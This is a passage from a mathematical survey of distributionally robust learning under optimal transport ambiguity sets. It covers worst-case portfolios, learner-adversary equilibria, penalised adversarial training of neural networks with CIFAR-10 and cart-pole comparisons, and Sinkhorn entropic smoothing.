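$$\sup_{\gamma<0}\Big\{1+\log(-\gamma)+\lambda\sum_i h(\gamma\theta_i\hat z_i/\lambda)\Big\}.$$

Sorting the holdings $\theta_i\hat z_i$ by size solves this problem exactly. Cutting an asset's return by a small percentage lowers wealth in proportion to that asset's share of the portfolio. The adversary gains from the cut only while the share exceeds $\lambda$, so it cuts the largest holdings until none has a share above $\lambda$. If the investor holds $k$ assets and $\lambda<1/k$, some share always exceeds $\lambda$, so the c-transform is infinite.

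For example, suppose the sample is a single month with returns of 1.2 and 0.8, and the investor splits the money equally. The holdings are worth 0.6 and 0.4, total wealth is 1, and the loss is 0. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary multiplies the first return by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$. That holding falls to 0.543, wealth falls to 0.943, and the loss rises to 0.059. The first asset's share is now 57.6%, so the optimal multiplier is 0.576. If the budget exceeds $\log1.5\approx0.41$, the adversary makes the two holdings equal and then cuts both. A robust investor therefore avoids portfolios in which a single holding can dominate.

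The change of variables $x_i=\log z_i$ turns the cost in this example into the 1-norm and the loss into $-\log\sum_i\theta_ie^{x_i}$, which is concave in $x$ and convex in $\theta$. The finite convex program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore applies. The sorting formula still has the advantage of replacing a large program with a fast calculation for each data point.

In a simulation from the paper, first released in 2023, Shafiee and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to 600 months of returns on ten US industry portfolios. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 months from this distribution and trained on each one. With a budget of 0.01, the robust portfolio earned an average of 0.90% a month on new data from the same distribution, against 0.85% for ordinary training. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.25 instead of 0.20. The improvement is modest, and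 the test used simulated data with no distribution shift. Ohnemus and colleagues also used simulated returns in their main portfolio tests of learned transport costs in 2025.

### Equilibria between learner and adversary

So far the adversary has responded to a fixed model. The adversary can also choose a distribution first, and the learner then responds with the best model for it. A Nash equilibrium consists of a model and a distribution such that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium distribution is also called a least favourable distribution. At equilibrium, the robust model simply minimises the expected loss under this one distribution.

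An equilibrium distribution is always a worst case for the robust model, but a worst-case distribution may not form an equilibrium with the robust choice. Suppose the learner predicts a number $\theta$, the loss is $|z-\theta|$, all data are at 0, the cost is squared distance, and the budget is 0.25. The robust choice is $\theta=0$, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. Moving all the data to 0.5 achieves this loss, but it does not form an equilibrium with $\theta=0$ because the learner could switch to $\theta=0.5$ and have no loss. Moving half of the data to 0.5 and half to $-0.5$ also gives a loss of 0.5 at $\theta=0$, and it does form an equilibrium because no other prediction has a lower expected loss.

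Shafiee and colleagues (in a paper whose later versions have a title beginning *Nash Equilibria*) prove that an equilibrium exists under weak conditions. The loss must be convex in the parameters and grow more slowly than the transport cost as data points move far away, and some continuity and compactness conditions must hold. The loss can have any shape as a function of the data, and the cost need not be convex. These conditions suffice because the expected loss is linear in the distribution, so a minimax theorem applies once the ambiguity set is compact. Computing the equilibrium is harder, because their finite convex programs for it require much the same assumptions as the original program for the worst-case loss.

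They used these programs to compare the two kinds of adversary on images. They trained a robust support vector machine on ten MNIST images to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. Both adversaries could change pixels, within the range from black to white, but not labels. The adversary facing the fixed robust classifier changed a few pixels in ways that looked like noise to a person. Some of the equilibrium adversary's images could deceive people too. At every positive budget tested, the equilibrium adversary turned one image of an 8 into what looked like a 3 that was not in the training set.

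Shafiee and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium adversary has to fool every possible classifier, not just one. The mathematics of the support vector machine supports this. The program selects masses $q_j$ and new images $z_j$, with labels $y_j=1$ for a 3 and $-1$ for an 8, to maximise $\sum_jq_j$ subject to $\sum_jq_jy_jz_j=0$ and the budget. For every linear classifier $\theta$, the selected images then contribute at least

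$$\sum_jq_j\big(1-y_j\langle\theta,z_j\rangle\big)=\sum_jq_j$$

to the expected hinge loss. The constraint makes the weighted sum of the selected images labelled 3 equal to the weighted sum of those labelled 8. To meet it, the adversary has to make the two classes look alike, which small noise-like changes would not do.

The experiment is only an illustration, with ten images, a linear classifier and no test on human subjects. Equilibrium distributions need not be unique, and for unrestricted inputs Shafiee and colleagues construct a continuum of them by dividing the same transport budget differently among the training points. The images therefore depend partly on which solution the solver returns.

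### A faster solver for piecewise concave losses

Finite convex programs become slow for large samples. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, avoid the large program but keep its convexity assumptions on the loss pieces, the cost and the support. They also require the pieces to be finite-valued, which excludes the usual representation of the 0-1 loss.

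For a fixed model, their method divides the budget among the training points. Let $V_i(b)$ be the largest expected loss that the adversary can obtain from training point $i$ with budget $b$. The worst-case loss is then the maximum of $\frac1N\sum_iV_i(b_i)$ over all budgets $b_i\ge0$ that average at most $\varepsilon$. Only this limit links the points, so for a given multiplier $\lambda$ the method chooses each $b_i$ separately to maximise $V_i(b_i)-\lambda b_i$. It raises $\lambda$ if the chosen budgets average more than $\varepsilon$ and lowers it if they average less.

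Evaluating $V_i$ is also simple. Some optimal plan splits each point between at most two loss pieces, so the method tries every pair of pieces and searches over how to divide the mass and the budget between them. The remaining step is to maximise one concave piece within a given transport cost of the training point. Chen and colleagues call the routine for this step an oracle, and any suitable convex solver can serve as one. The number of oracle calls grows only polylogarithmically as the required accuracy increases. But the work for each training point grows with the square of $K$, the number of pieces, so the method is still impractical for deep networks.

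In each training iteration, the adversary computes a worst-case distribution for the current model, and the learner takes a gradient step against it. After about $1/\delta^2$ iterations, the averages of their choices are within $\delta$ of an equilibrium. In the reported experiments, the method significantly outperformed leading solvers applied to the convex reformulations.

The average distribution gains support points as the iterations proceed, so a final step compresses it. For a model with $n$ parameters, Chen and colleagues prove that some equilibrium distribution has at most $\min\{N+n+1,KN\}$ support points, and that this bound is tight. A worst-case distribution for a fixed model needs at most $N+1$. An equilibrium distribution may need more because it must also leave the learner with no better model.

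When the predictor is linear, the data are unrestricted and the cost is a power of a norm, the one-dimensional search gives the exact worst-case loss for any univariate loss, including those used in phase retrieval and truncated regression. Training is exact if the loss is convex in the score and heuristic otherwise. For convex losses, Toland's duality extends exact training to nonconvex costs if the search over $\gamma$ is global, as it is for log-optimal portfolios. The solver of Chen and colleagues approximates the exact solution to any chosen accuracy for losses with a moderate number of concave pieces that are convex in the parameters. Learned costs are a heuristic because their coverage is not guaranteed. For neural networks, these results apply at most to a linear last layer on fixed features, and only if the adversary moves the features instead of the raw inputs.

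## Penalised adversaries for neural networks

The one-dimensional search works only for linear predictors. In a deep network the adversary searches over every pixel, and duality does not make that search easier. One way to simplify it is to fix the multiplier $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of transport cost, instead of the budget. The learner then trains against an adversary that can move the data any distance but is penalised for every move. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the search is easy for any smooth network. But so large a penalty may leave the adversary with almost no move worth making, so recent work concentrates on smaller values of $\lambda$.

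### A fixed price instead of a fixed budget

The penalised problem is

$$\min_\theta\ F(\theta),\qquad F(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\big\{\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,\hat z_i)\big\}.$$

This is the dual objective without the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ or the minimisation over $\lambda$. By the duality argument, $F(\theta)$ is also the largest value, over all distributions, of the expected loss minus $\lambda$ times the optimal transport discrepancy.

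A penalty weight does not always correspond to a single budget. In the threshold example, the adversary moves either all the data or none, except at a weight of exactly 1, where moving any fraction gives the same objective value, so no weight corresponds to the budget of 0.25 alone. Even at a fixed weight, how far the adversary moves the data changes during training, because it moves the data less once the loss around the data is flatter.

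### Ascent in the data, descent in the parameters

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned the penalised problem into a training method for neural networks. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a training point $\hat z$.
2. Starting from $\hat z$, take gradient steps in $z$ that increase $\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,\hat z)$, until $z$ is close to a maximiser $z^*$.
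3. Take one gradient step in $\theta$ that decreases $\ell(\theta,z^*)$, with $z^*$ held fixed.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the best destination $z^*$ fixed in the last step, even though it depends on $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ changes the penalised loss directly and also shifts $z^*$, but the penalised loss is flat in $z$ at its maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect. If the maximiser is unique, the gradient of the c-transform is therefore $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,z^*)$.

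Step 2 is reliable when the penalised loss has a single peak. Let $L$ now be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient $\nabla_z\ell$, not of the loss, so that the loss curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction. The squared distance $\|z-\hat z\|_2^2$ has curvature 2 in every direction, so the curvature of the penalised loss is at most $L-2\lambda$. When $\lambda>L/2$, the penalised loss is therefore strongly concave in $z$, and gradient ascent approaches its single peak at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\lambda\ge L$ because they assume only that the cost has curvature of at least 1, as half the squared distance does.

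Strong concavity also makes the best destination change smoothly with $\theta$, so $F$ has a Lipschitz gradient if the loss is smooth in both arguments. For losses that are not convex in the parameters, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm of $F$ falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations, down to a floor proportional to the error in the ascent. Ordinary training of such models usually has the same rate, and here too the method may settle at a poor stationary point. The constants in the bound grow without limit as $\lambda$ falls towards $L/2$.

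The method also yields a certificate, since by weak duality $\lambda\varepsilon+F(\theta)$ is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every budget $\varepsilon$. When $\lambda>L/2$, gradient ascent can compute this bound to any accuracy. The certificate also covers pointwise attacks that use at most $\varepsilon$ on each point. It is tight at the budget that the adversary uses under the penalty $\lambda$. For the loss $1-\cos z$, a single data point at $\pi/2$ and $\lambda=0.6$, the adversary moves the point by 0.66, which uses a budget of 0.43 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.61. The certificate at that budget is also 1.61. At a budget of 0.1, the certificate with the same $\lambda$ is 1.41, while the true worst-case loss is 1.31.

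### What concavity costs

If the data point is at 0 instead, the penalised loss is strongly concave when $\lambda>0.5$, because the loss $1-\cos z$ has $L=1$. At $\lambda=0.6$ its peak is at 0, so the adversary leaves the point there and gains nothing. The same holds for every $\lambda>0.5$, because $1-\cos z$ never exceeds $z^2/2$. For a positive budget $\varepsilon$ up to $\pi^2$, the worst case moves all the mass by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the optimal multiplier is $\sin(\sqrt\varepsilon)/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)$, which is always less than 0.5. The concavity condition therefore excludes every positive budget here, however small.

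At $\lambda=0.1$ the adversary does best by moving the data point from 0 to near $\pm2.60$, where the loss is 1.85 and the transport penalty is 0.67, for a net gain of about 1.18. But the gradient of the penalised loss is zero at 0, so gradient ascent started there never moves and gives a gain of 0. In this example, a tiny random perturbation would be enough to start the climb. When there are many peaks in thousands of dimensions, the climb may end at a peak that isn't the highest.

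A fixed penalty $\lambda$ and a fixed transport budget can favour different models. At $\lambda=0.1$, the penalised objective is 1.18 for the model above and 1.5 for a model whose loss is 1.5 everywhere, so penalised training selects the first. The adversary's transport cost against the first model is $2.60^2\approx6.74$. With a budget of 6.74, the worst-case loss is 1.85 for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so the second is better.

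For networks of rectified linear units, no penalty $\lambda$ is large enough to make the adversary's problem concave. The slope of $\max\{0,z\}$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$, and subtracting a smooth quadratic cannot remove the jump. With $\lambda=1$ and a data point at $-0.1$, the adversary does best by moving the point to 0.4, for a net gain of 0.15, but the loss is flat at $-0.1$, so gradient ascent stays there. With a larger $\lambda$, the same failure occurs, but only for data points closer to 0. Sinha and colleagues prove that the adversary's maximisation is NP-hard for such networks and recommend smooth activations such as exponential linear units.

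A smooth network may have a finite $L$, but a useful bound on it is hard to find. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, point out that upper bounds even on the ordinary Lipschitz constant reach the order of a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and that curvature is generally no easier to bound. At any peak of the penalised objective, the distance the adversary has moved the input equals the slope of the loss divided by $2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ has to exceed half of a very loose bound, the adversary barely moves the input, and robust training becomes nearly the same as ordinary training.

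In 2017, Sinha and colleagues tested a penalty parameter near the boundary, about 0.37, by training a small convolutional network with exponential linear units on MNIST. They report that the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They suggest checking concavity by measuring the curvature at each training point, which is a weaker test than concavity everywhere. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The network kept a clean accuracy of at least 99% and withstood gradient attacks better than networks trained on pointwise attacks of matching size. It did worse than other methods against large attacks, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a heuristic, like the others, when the penalty parameter is low. The 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10 below supports this, since the same procedure does slightly worse than pointwise training when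 the penalty parameter doesn't guarantee concavity.

### Wasted transport

When the penalised loss has many peaks, nobody can tell directly how far the adversary's solution is from the best one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a partial test that compares the destinations of different data points. The transport map $T$ sends each data point $\hat z_i$ to its destination $T(\hat z_i)$, and the adversary's error is the amount by which its average penalised loss falls short of $F(\theta)$.

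An optimal map has a property called cyclical monotonicity. If we permute the destinations among the data points in any way, the total squared distance cannot fall:

$$\sum_i\|T(\hat z_i)-\hat z_i\|_2^2\ \le\ \sum_i\|T(\hat z_{\sigma(i)})-\hat z_i\|_2^2\qquad\text{for every permutation }\sigma.$$

The proof takes two lines. Each data point's penalised loss is at least as high at its own destination as at the one the permutation assigns to it. When we add up these inequalities over all points, the losses cancel because both sides contain the same destinations. Only the distances remain, so the proof works for a loss of any shape.

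A map without this property pays more than it needs to for the distribution it produces. The Monge gap $\mathcal M(T)$ measures the waste, as the average squared distance under $T$ minus the least average squared distance that produces the same distribution. Rerouting the mass along the cheapest plan leaves the expected loss unchanged and saves $\lambda\mathcal M(T)$, so

$$\text{adversary's error}\ \ge\ \lambda\,\mathcal M(T).$$

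In one dimension, gradient ascent from each data point never wastes transport in this way if the steps are small enough. When two moving points meet, the loss has the same gradient for both, but the penalty pulls the one that started farther right more strongly to the right, so the points cannot cross.

Even in two dimensions, gradient ascent can move points farther than needed to reach the same set of destinations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues consider a loss with two elongated hills, one of height 200 at $(6,2)$ and one of height 500 at $(-6,-2)$, and a penalty coefficient of 3. Gradient ascent moves the data point $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ on the lower hill and the data point $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$ on the higher one. Exchanging the two destinations would reduce the average squared distance from 18.3 to 14.0. The Monge gap is therefore 4.3, and the adversary's error is at least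 $3\times4.3\approx13$.

The true error is far larger because the lower hill is a poor destination. Sending both points to $(-3.96,-2.00)$ would raise the average penalised loss by about 145. The Monge gap detects wasted travel but not poorly chosen destinations, so a gap of zero is not evidence of a strong adversary. An adversary that never moves any data also has a gap of zero. In the cosine example at $\lambda=0.1$, the point stuck at 0 has a Monge gap of 0 and an error of 1.18.

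A weak adversary can also halt training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues subtract a constant $b$ from the two-hill loss and multiply the result by a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. They set $b$ to the average height at the two points gradient ascent reached. At the starting value $\theta=1$, the computed gradient in $\theta$ is exactly zero, so $\theta$ never changes. With a better adversary, the gradient is positive and $\theta$ starts to fall.

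For losses that are convex in the parameters and have bounded gradients, they prove that after $H$ steps of projected gradient descent, the penalised objective at the average of the iterates exceeds its minimum by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt H$ plus the adversary's average error. They expect similar behaviour near local minima for nonconvex models but do not prove it. The theorem requires the error to be small, but the Monge gap bounds the error only from below, so removing the gap eliminates one source of error without bounding the others.

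### Multi-start particle ascent

The penalised problems for different data points share the same loss and differ only in where the quadratic penalty is centred. A good destination for one point may therefore be good for its neighbours as well. Multi-start particle ascent, the first of two remedies that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, uses this to share destinations across a batch:

1. Start with a pool of candidates that contains every data point in the batch.
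2. Give each data point the candidate with the highest penalised loss for that data point. Several data points may choose the same one.
3. Improve each data point's candidate with a fixed number of gradient steps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, and finish with one more round of choosing.

After the last step, no data point would have a higher net value (height minus transport cost) at another point's destination, which implies cyclical monotonicity on the batch. In the two-hill example, the data point $(-1,1)$ starts at a height of 34. Moving to the other point's position, $(1,-1)$, gives a height of 85.5 at a transport cost of 24. The net value of 61.5 is higher than 34, so the point moves there, and both points then climb the higher hill.

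The method can also do worse than plain ascent, because a data point may jump to a candidate that starts higher but leads to a lower local maximum than the point's own. Running ascent before the first exchange would ensure that the result is never worse than plain ascent, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that this order gave larger errors in their experiments. It also doesn't guarantee global optimality.

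The original order has a guarantee for a fixed model and any positive transport penalty. Suppose the loss and its gradient are Lipschitz in the data, and the data come independently from a distribution with finite second moments and positive density everywhere. Then, for any tolerance $\delta$, the probability that the adversary's error on the batch is at most $\delta$ tends to 1 as the batch grows. This holds because, in a large enough batch, nearly every data point has another close to its best destination, and the first exchange finds it. The proof does not use the gradient steps, which cannot increase the error.

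So the theorem in effect describes a search by random sampling. As is usual for such searches, the required batch size grows quickly with the dimension $m$ of the data, at least like $\delta^{-m/2}$. That may be manageable for two uncertain physical parameters, but for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a batch of 256. The exchange step also takes time proportional to the square of the batch size.

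### Maps that are gradients of convex functions

Multi-start ascent finds destinations only for the current batch. The second remedy learns one map for all inputs and makes it cyclically monotone by construction. Rockafellar proved that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when its values are gradients (or, at kinks, subgradients) of a single convex function. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues represent the convex function by an input-convex neural network $\psi_\omega$ with weights $\omega$, and set $T_\omega(\hat z)=\nabla\psi_\omega(\hat z)$.

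Such a network is convex in its input because each layer applies a convex, nondecreasing activation to a sum in which the previous layer's outputs have nonnegative weights. The weights that connect the input directly to later layers may have any sign. The output also includes a quadratic term. Training alternates between several gradient steps on the map's weights $\omega$ and one step that trains the classifier on the moved data.

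The architecture rules out wasted transport, but it doesn't make the search for $\omega$ convex, so ascent can still end at a weak map. A smooth network also can't represent every optimal map exactly. In the cosine example at $\lambda=0.1$, the optimal map sends data points just to the right of 0 to about 2.60 and those just to the left to about $-2.60$. It jumps at 0, but the gradient of a smooth function must pass through all the values in between.

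The quadratic term mattered more than the size of the network. It adds a linear map $A^\top Az$ to the adversary's move, and this map can shift the image in only as many directions as $A$ has rows. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of rows from 16 to 512 in a small network raised the classifier's accuracy under a gradient attack from 47.6% to 58.1% and the runtime from 3,118 to 4,037 seconds. A much larger network with 8 rows reached 57.3% and took 6,439 seconds.

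### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared eight training methods on CIFAR-10. Each started from a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on clean images for 200 epochs, and the robust methods trained it for another 50. The penalised methods used $\lambda=30$. Pointwise training could perturb each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, the same limit as in the attacks at test time. Two methods sample from a smoothed worst-case distribution, one using Sinkhorn regularisation and the other a gradient flow. AutoAttack is a suite of attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The corruption score averages over 15 kinds of noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity.

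| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | not given |
| Ascent from each data point | 90.08 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Pointwise training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Gradient flow | 91.03 | 50.37 | 81.10 | 6,396 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00 | 49.61 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.46 | 44.27 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
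| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| Input-convex network map | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

The two new methods are clearly the most accurate under attack, and they lose less clean accuracy than the other robust methods. The input-convex map's lead doesn't seem to come from gradients that mislead attackers. Its accuracy falls only from 58.11% under a standard gradient attack to 57.71% under AutoAttack, while that of ascent from each data point falls from 52.41% to 48.86%.

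Ordinary training still performs best under natural shifts. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, it reaches 87.12% accuracy, compared with 82.56% for the input-convex map, and it also leads on the similar CIFAR-10.2. The new methods' advantage on corrupted images comes from the severely corrupted ones. At the lowest severity, ordinary training is more accurate than either new method.

Ascent from each data point takes a third of the time that the input-convex map takes, although the main text describes the map as faster than every other distributionally robust baseline. An appendix gives the runtimes in seconds per epoch on four A100 processors, but the main text reads as if they covered all of training. The table has one number per method and no spread over repeated runs.

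Cyclical monotonicity probably does not explain these gains. Any map that moves every point by at most half the distance to its nearest neighbour is cyclically monotone, because no point is closer to another point's destination than to its own. Pointwise training moves images by at most 0.5, so it can violate cyclical monotonicity only between images less than 1 apart. A distance of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 colour values changes each by under 2% of its range, so such images would look almost identical. The tiny Monge gap of 0.0008 reported for pointwise training probably reflects near-duplicates or estimation error.

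Exchanges between different photographs must also have been rare in multi-start ascent. At $\lambda=30$, the penalty for moving an image a distance of 1 is 30, and cross-entropy rises by 30 only if the probability of the correct class falls by a factor of about $10^{13}$. Multi-start ascent also took 30 gradient steps, compared with 20 for ascent from each data point, and used a different step-size rule. These differences may account for much of its lead. The reported step sizes, 0.1 and then 0.05, exceed the limit of $1/30$ that its theorem sets for this $\lambda$, so the theorem would not cover the experiment even with an enormous batch.

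For the input-convex map, a decreasing penalty helped a little more. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 60 to 30 in five stages and kept the learned map between stages, AutoAttack accuracy rose to 58.92% with the same number of ascent steps.

### Evidence from low-dimensional problems

Exchanges can matter more when data points lie close together. In a robust least-squares problem with one uncertain number and ten samples, ascent from each data point is already cyclically monotone, yet multi-start ascent still gave lower test losses. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute this to the extra starting points. In a logistic regression test on 512 fixed image features, multi-start ascent had the second-smallest Monge gap but was not the second most accurate method. Both results suggest that finding better local maxima matters more than avoiding wasted transport.

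Their strongest results come from a control task in which a cart must balance a pole whose mass and length are uncertain. The adversary chooses these two values, with the penalty set to 1. The table shows how many steps the controller kept the pole balanced on average, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Training method | Original range | Shorter pole, outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 186 | 156 |
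| Ascent from each data point | 342 | 236 |
| Multi-start ascent | 570 | 342 |
| Input-convex network map | 829 | 562 |

The standard errors are below 10 steps, so the differences are far larger than the variation between test runs. The controllers' training objective is nonconvex in the parameters, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Updating the model and the adversary together

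All these methods take many adversary steps for each learner step. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead updates both simultaneously. The method stores each data point's current destination between iterations. Each iteration takes one gradient ascent step on the penalised loss for the destinations and one descent step for the model.

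Their analysis treats the destinations as a transport map on a reference distribution that has a density, so it does not address the effect of a finite sample. The loss must have a Lipschitz gradient in the parameters and the data jointly. In place of concavity, Cheng and colleagues assume a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. For almost every starting point, the penalised loss $h$ must have a unique maximiser, and for some $\mu>0$ it must satisfy

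$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_z h(z)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(\max h-h(z)\big)\qquad\text{for every } z.$$

The method then reaches a point where the gradient of $F$ is at most $\delta$ within a number of iterations of order $1/\delta^2$.

The theorem formally allows every penalty $\lambda$, but below $L/2$ it relies mainly on the condition. The condition permits some nonconcave functions, but it forces every point with zero gradient to be a global maximum, which is in doubt for a neural network. The cosine example at $\lambda=0.1$ violates the condition in two ways, because the gradient vanishes at 0, where the function is far below its maximum, and there are two maximisers instead of one.

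Cheng and colleagues also analyse the game in the opposite order, with the learner responding to the adversary. Here they assume that the average loss over the moved data stays strongly convex in the parameters throughout training. This is weaker than requiring strong convexity for every data point, but hard to verify in advance. A further variant replaces this assumption with a condition on how strongly the parameters and the data interact, and must solve a small optimisation problem in each iteration to find where to move the data.

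Moving both at once can save computation. In a two-dimensional regression with 200 samples and a penalty parameter of 1, the method needed 751 gradient evaluations for the destinations, while a version that solved the adversary's problem fully in each iteration needed 1,078 to reach the same solution. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues moved the data in an autoencoder's compressed representation, which had 32 dimensions for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. They then trained a second network to reproduce the moves, so that it could produce worst-case versions of new images. This network has no convexity constraint. The unconstrained map in the CIFAR-10 table is related, but it is trained directly on the penalised loss instead of being trained to reproduce computed moves.

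### Constraints on the decision

Constraints on the learner's parameters can make an ordinary gradient step awkward, as when the parameters describe traffic flows through a network. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which avoids projecting points back onto the feasible set. Each iteration minimises a linear approximation of the objective over the feasible set, then moves part of the way towards the minimiser. For traffic, the linear problem amounts to finding shortest routes at current travel times.

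Unlike the penalised methods, this method keeps the budget and optimises $\lambda$ along with the decision. It replaces the adversary's maximum over $z$ with a smooth average that gives most weight to high values. Villuendas and colleagues show that $\lambda$ can be confined to a bounded interval and that the variance of the sampled gradients is bounded, which a standard convergence analysis of Frank-Wolfe requires.

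They assume that the loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable in the decision. It may have any shape in the data as long as its gradient with respect to the decision is continuous in the data. The feasible set must be convex, and both it and the set of possible data points must be closed and bounded. The transport cost must lie between two positive multiples of squared Euclidean distance. Traffic assignment, one of their two examples, meets the convexity condition. The other, a spanning tree problem with costs for pairs of edges, meets it only if the symmetric part of the cost matrix is positive semidefinite, which nonnegative costs do not guarantee. In both examples, they report that ordinary training underestimates the cost of its solution on new data, whereas robust training overestimates the cost of its own.

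For neural networks with smooth activations, penalised training computes the adversary's objective to numerical accuracy if $\lambda$ exceeds half of a valid bound on $L$. The resulting certificate bounds the worst-case loss from above at every budget, but training is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point. For smaller $\lambda$, and for any network of rectified linear units, ascent from the data points, multi-start ascent and input-convex maps are heuristics at practical batch sizes, and the values they compute may be below the true worst case. For linear classifiers on fixed features, and for other losses that are convex in the parameters, training comes as close to the optimum as the adversary's error allows. When decisions are constrained and the loss is convex in the decision, the Frank-Wolfe method solves a smoothed approximation of the problem.

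## Entropic smoothing and sampling from the worst case

Gradient ascent seeks a single best destination for each data point, and with the penalties used in practice it may converge to a poor one. Entropic smoothing changes the adversary's problem by penalizing concentrated probability. The adversary then spreads each data point over many destinations, and a smooth average replaces the maximum. Random sampling can estimate this average for a loss of any shape, but it may almost never draw the destinations that contribute most to it.

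### Transport with a charge for concentration

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure closeness with the Sinkhorn discrepancy, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost:

$$d_{c,\alpha}(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb E_{(Z,\hat Z)\sim\pi}\big[c(Z,\hat Z)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\nu\otimes\hat P\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\alpha\ge0$ is the entropy weight, and the base measure $\nu$ describes where data could lie. Common choices of $\nu$ are ordinary volume, a Gaussian distribution, and equal weights on a finite list of points. The relative entropy KL is the average, under $\pi$, of the logarithm of the density of $\pi$ relative to $\nu\otimes\hat P$, the plan that spreads mass according to $\nu$ regardless of the starting point.

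If $Q_i$ again records where the probability of training point $\hat z_i$ goes, the adversary pays

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big\{\mathbb E_{Q_i}\big[c(Z,\hat z_i)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,\nu)\Big\}.$$

When $\nu$ is continuous, a single point has infinite relative entropy, so the adversary cannot leave a training point where it is, and the sample lies outside the ambiguity set. The adversary minimizes transport cost plus the entropy penalty by replacing each training point with a blurred copy, whose density relative to $\nu$ is proportional to $e^{-c(z,\hat z_i)/\alpha}$. For squared distance and ordinary volume, this is a Gaussian around $\hat z_i$ with variance $\alpha/2$ in each coordinate. The ambiguity set is empty if the budget is below this minimum, and robust training reduces to ordinary training on noisy data if the budget equals it.

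In *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) take $\nu$ to be a probability distribution, so the entropy term is never negative. They show that the Sinkhorn set then lies inside the transport set with the same budget and shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. In the limit, it contains at most $\nu$. With ordinary volume as the base measure, the entropy term can be negative, and this containment can fail.

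Suppose that the threshold example allows only the positions 0 and 1, each with base weight one half. An adversary that moves a fraction $q$ of the data from 0 to 1 pays

$$q+\alpha\big(\log2+q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the cost is 0.069 even if all the data stays at 0. Within the budget of 0.25, the adversary can move 23.5% of the data, so the worst-case loss is 0.235 instead of 0.25. With $\alpha=1$, every distribution has a cost of at least 0.38, so none is within the budget.

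### A smooth maximum and its Gibbs distribution

As in the dual for ordinary transport, a multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the budget constraint with a penalty, and the problem separates over the training points. Let $h(z)=\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,\hat z_i)$ be the penalised loss and $\eta=\lambda\alpha$ the smoothing temperature. For each training point, the adversary maximises $\mathbb E_Q[h(Z)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)$ over all distributions $Q$.

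This problem has an explicit solution. Let $G$ be the Gibbs distribution, whose density relative to $\nu$ is $e^{h(z)/\eta}/\mathbb E_\nu[e^{h/\eta}]$. Taking the logarithm of this density, solving for $h$ and averaging over $Q$ gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[h(Z)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)=\eta\log\mathbb E_{\nu}\big[e^{h(Z)/\eta}\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,G).$$

Relative entropy between two probability distributions is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best choice is therefore $Q=G$, and the first term on the right is the smoothed c-transform. The dual problem is

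$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\log\mathbb E_{Z\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta,Z)-\lambda c(Z,\hat z_i)}{\lambda\alpha}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

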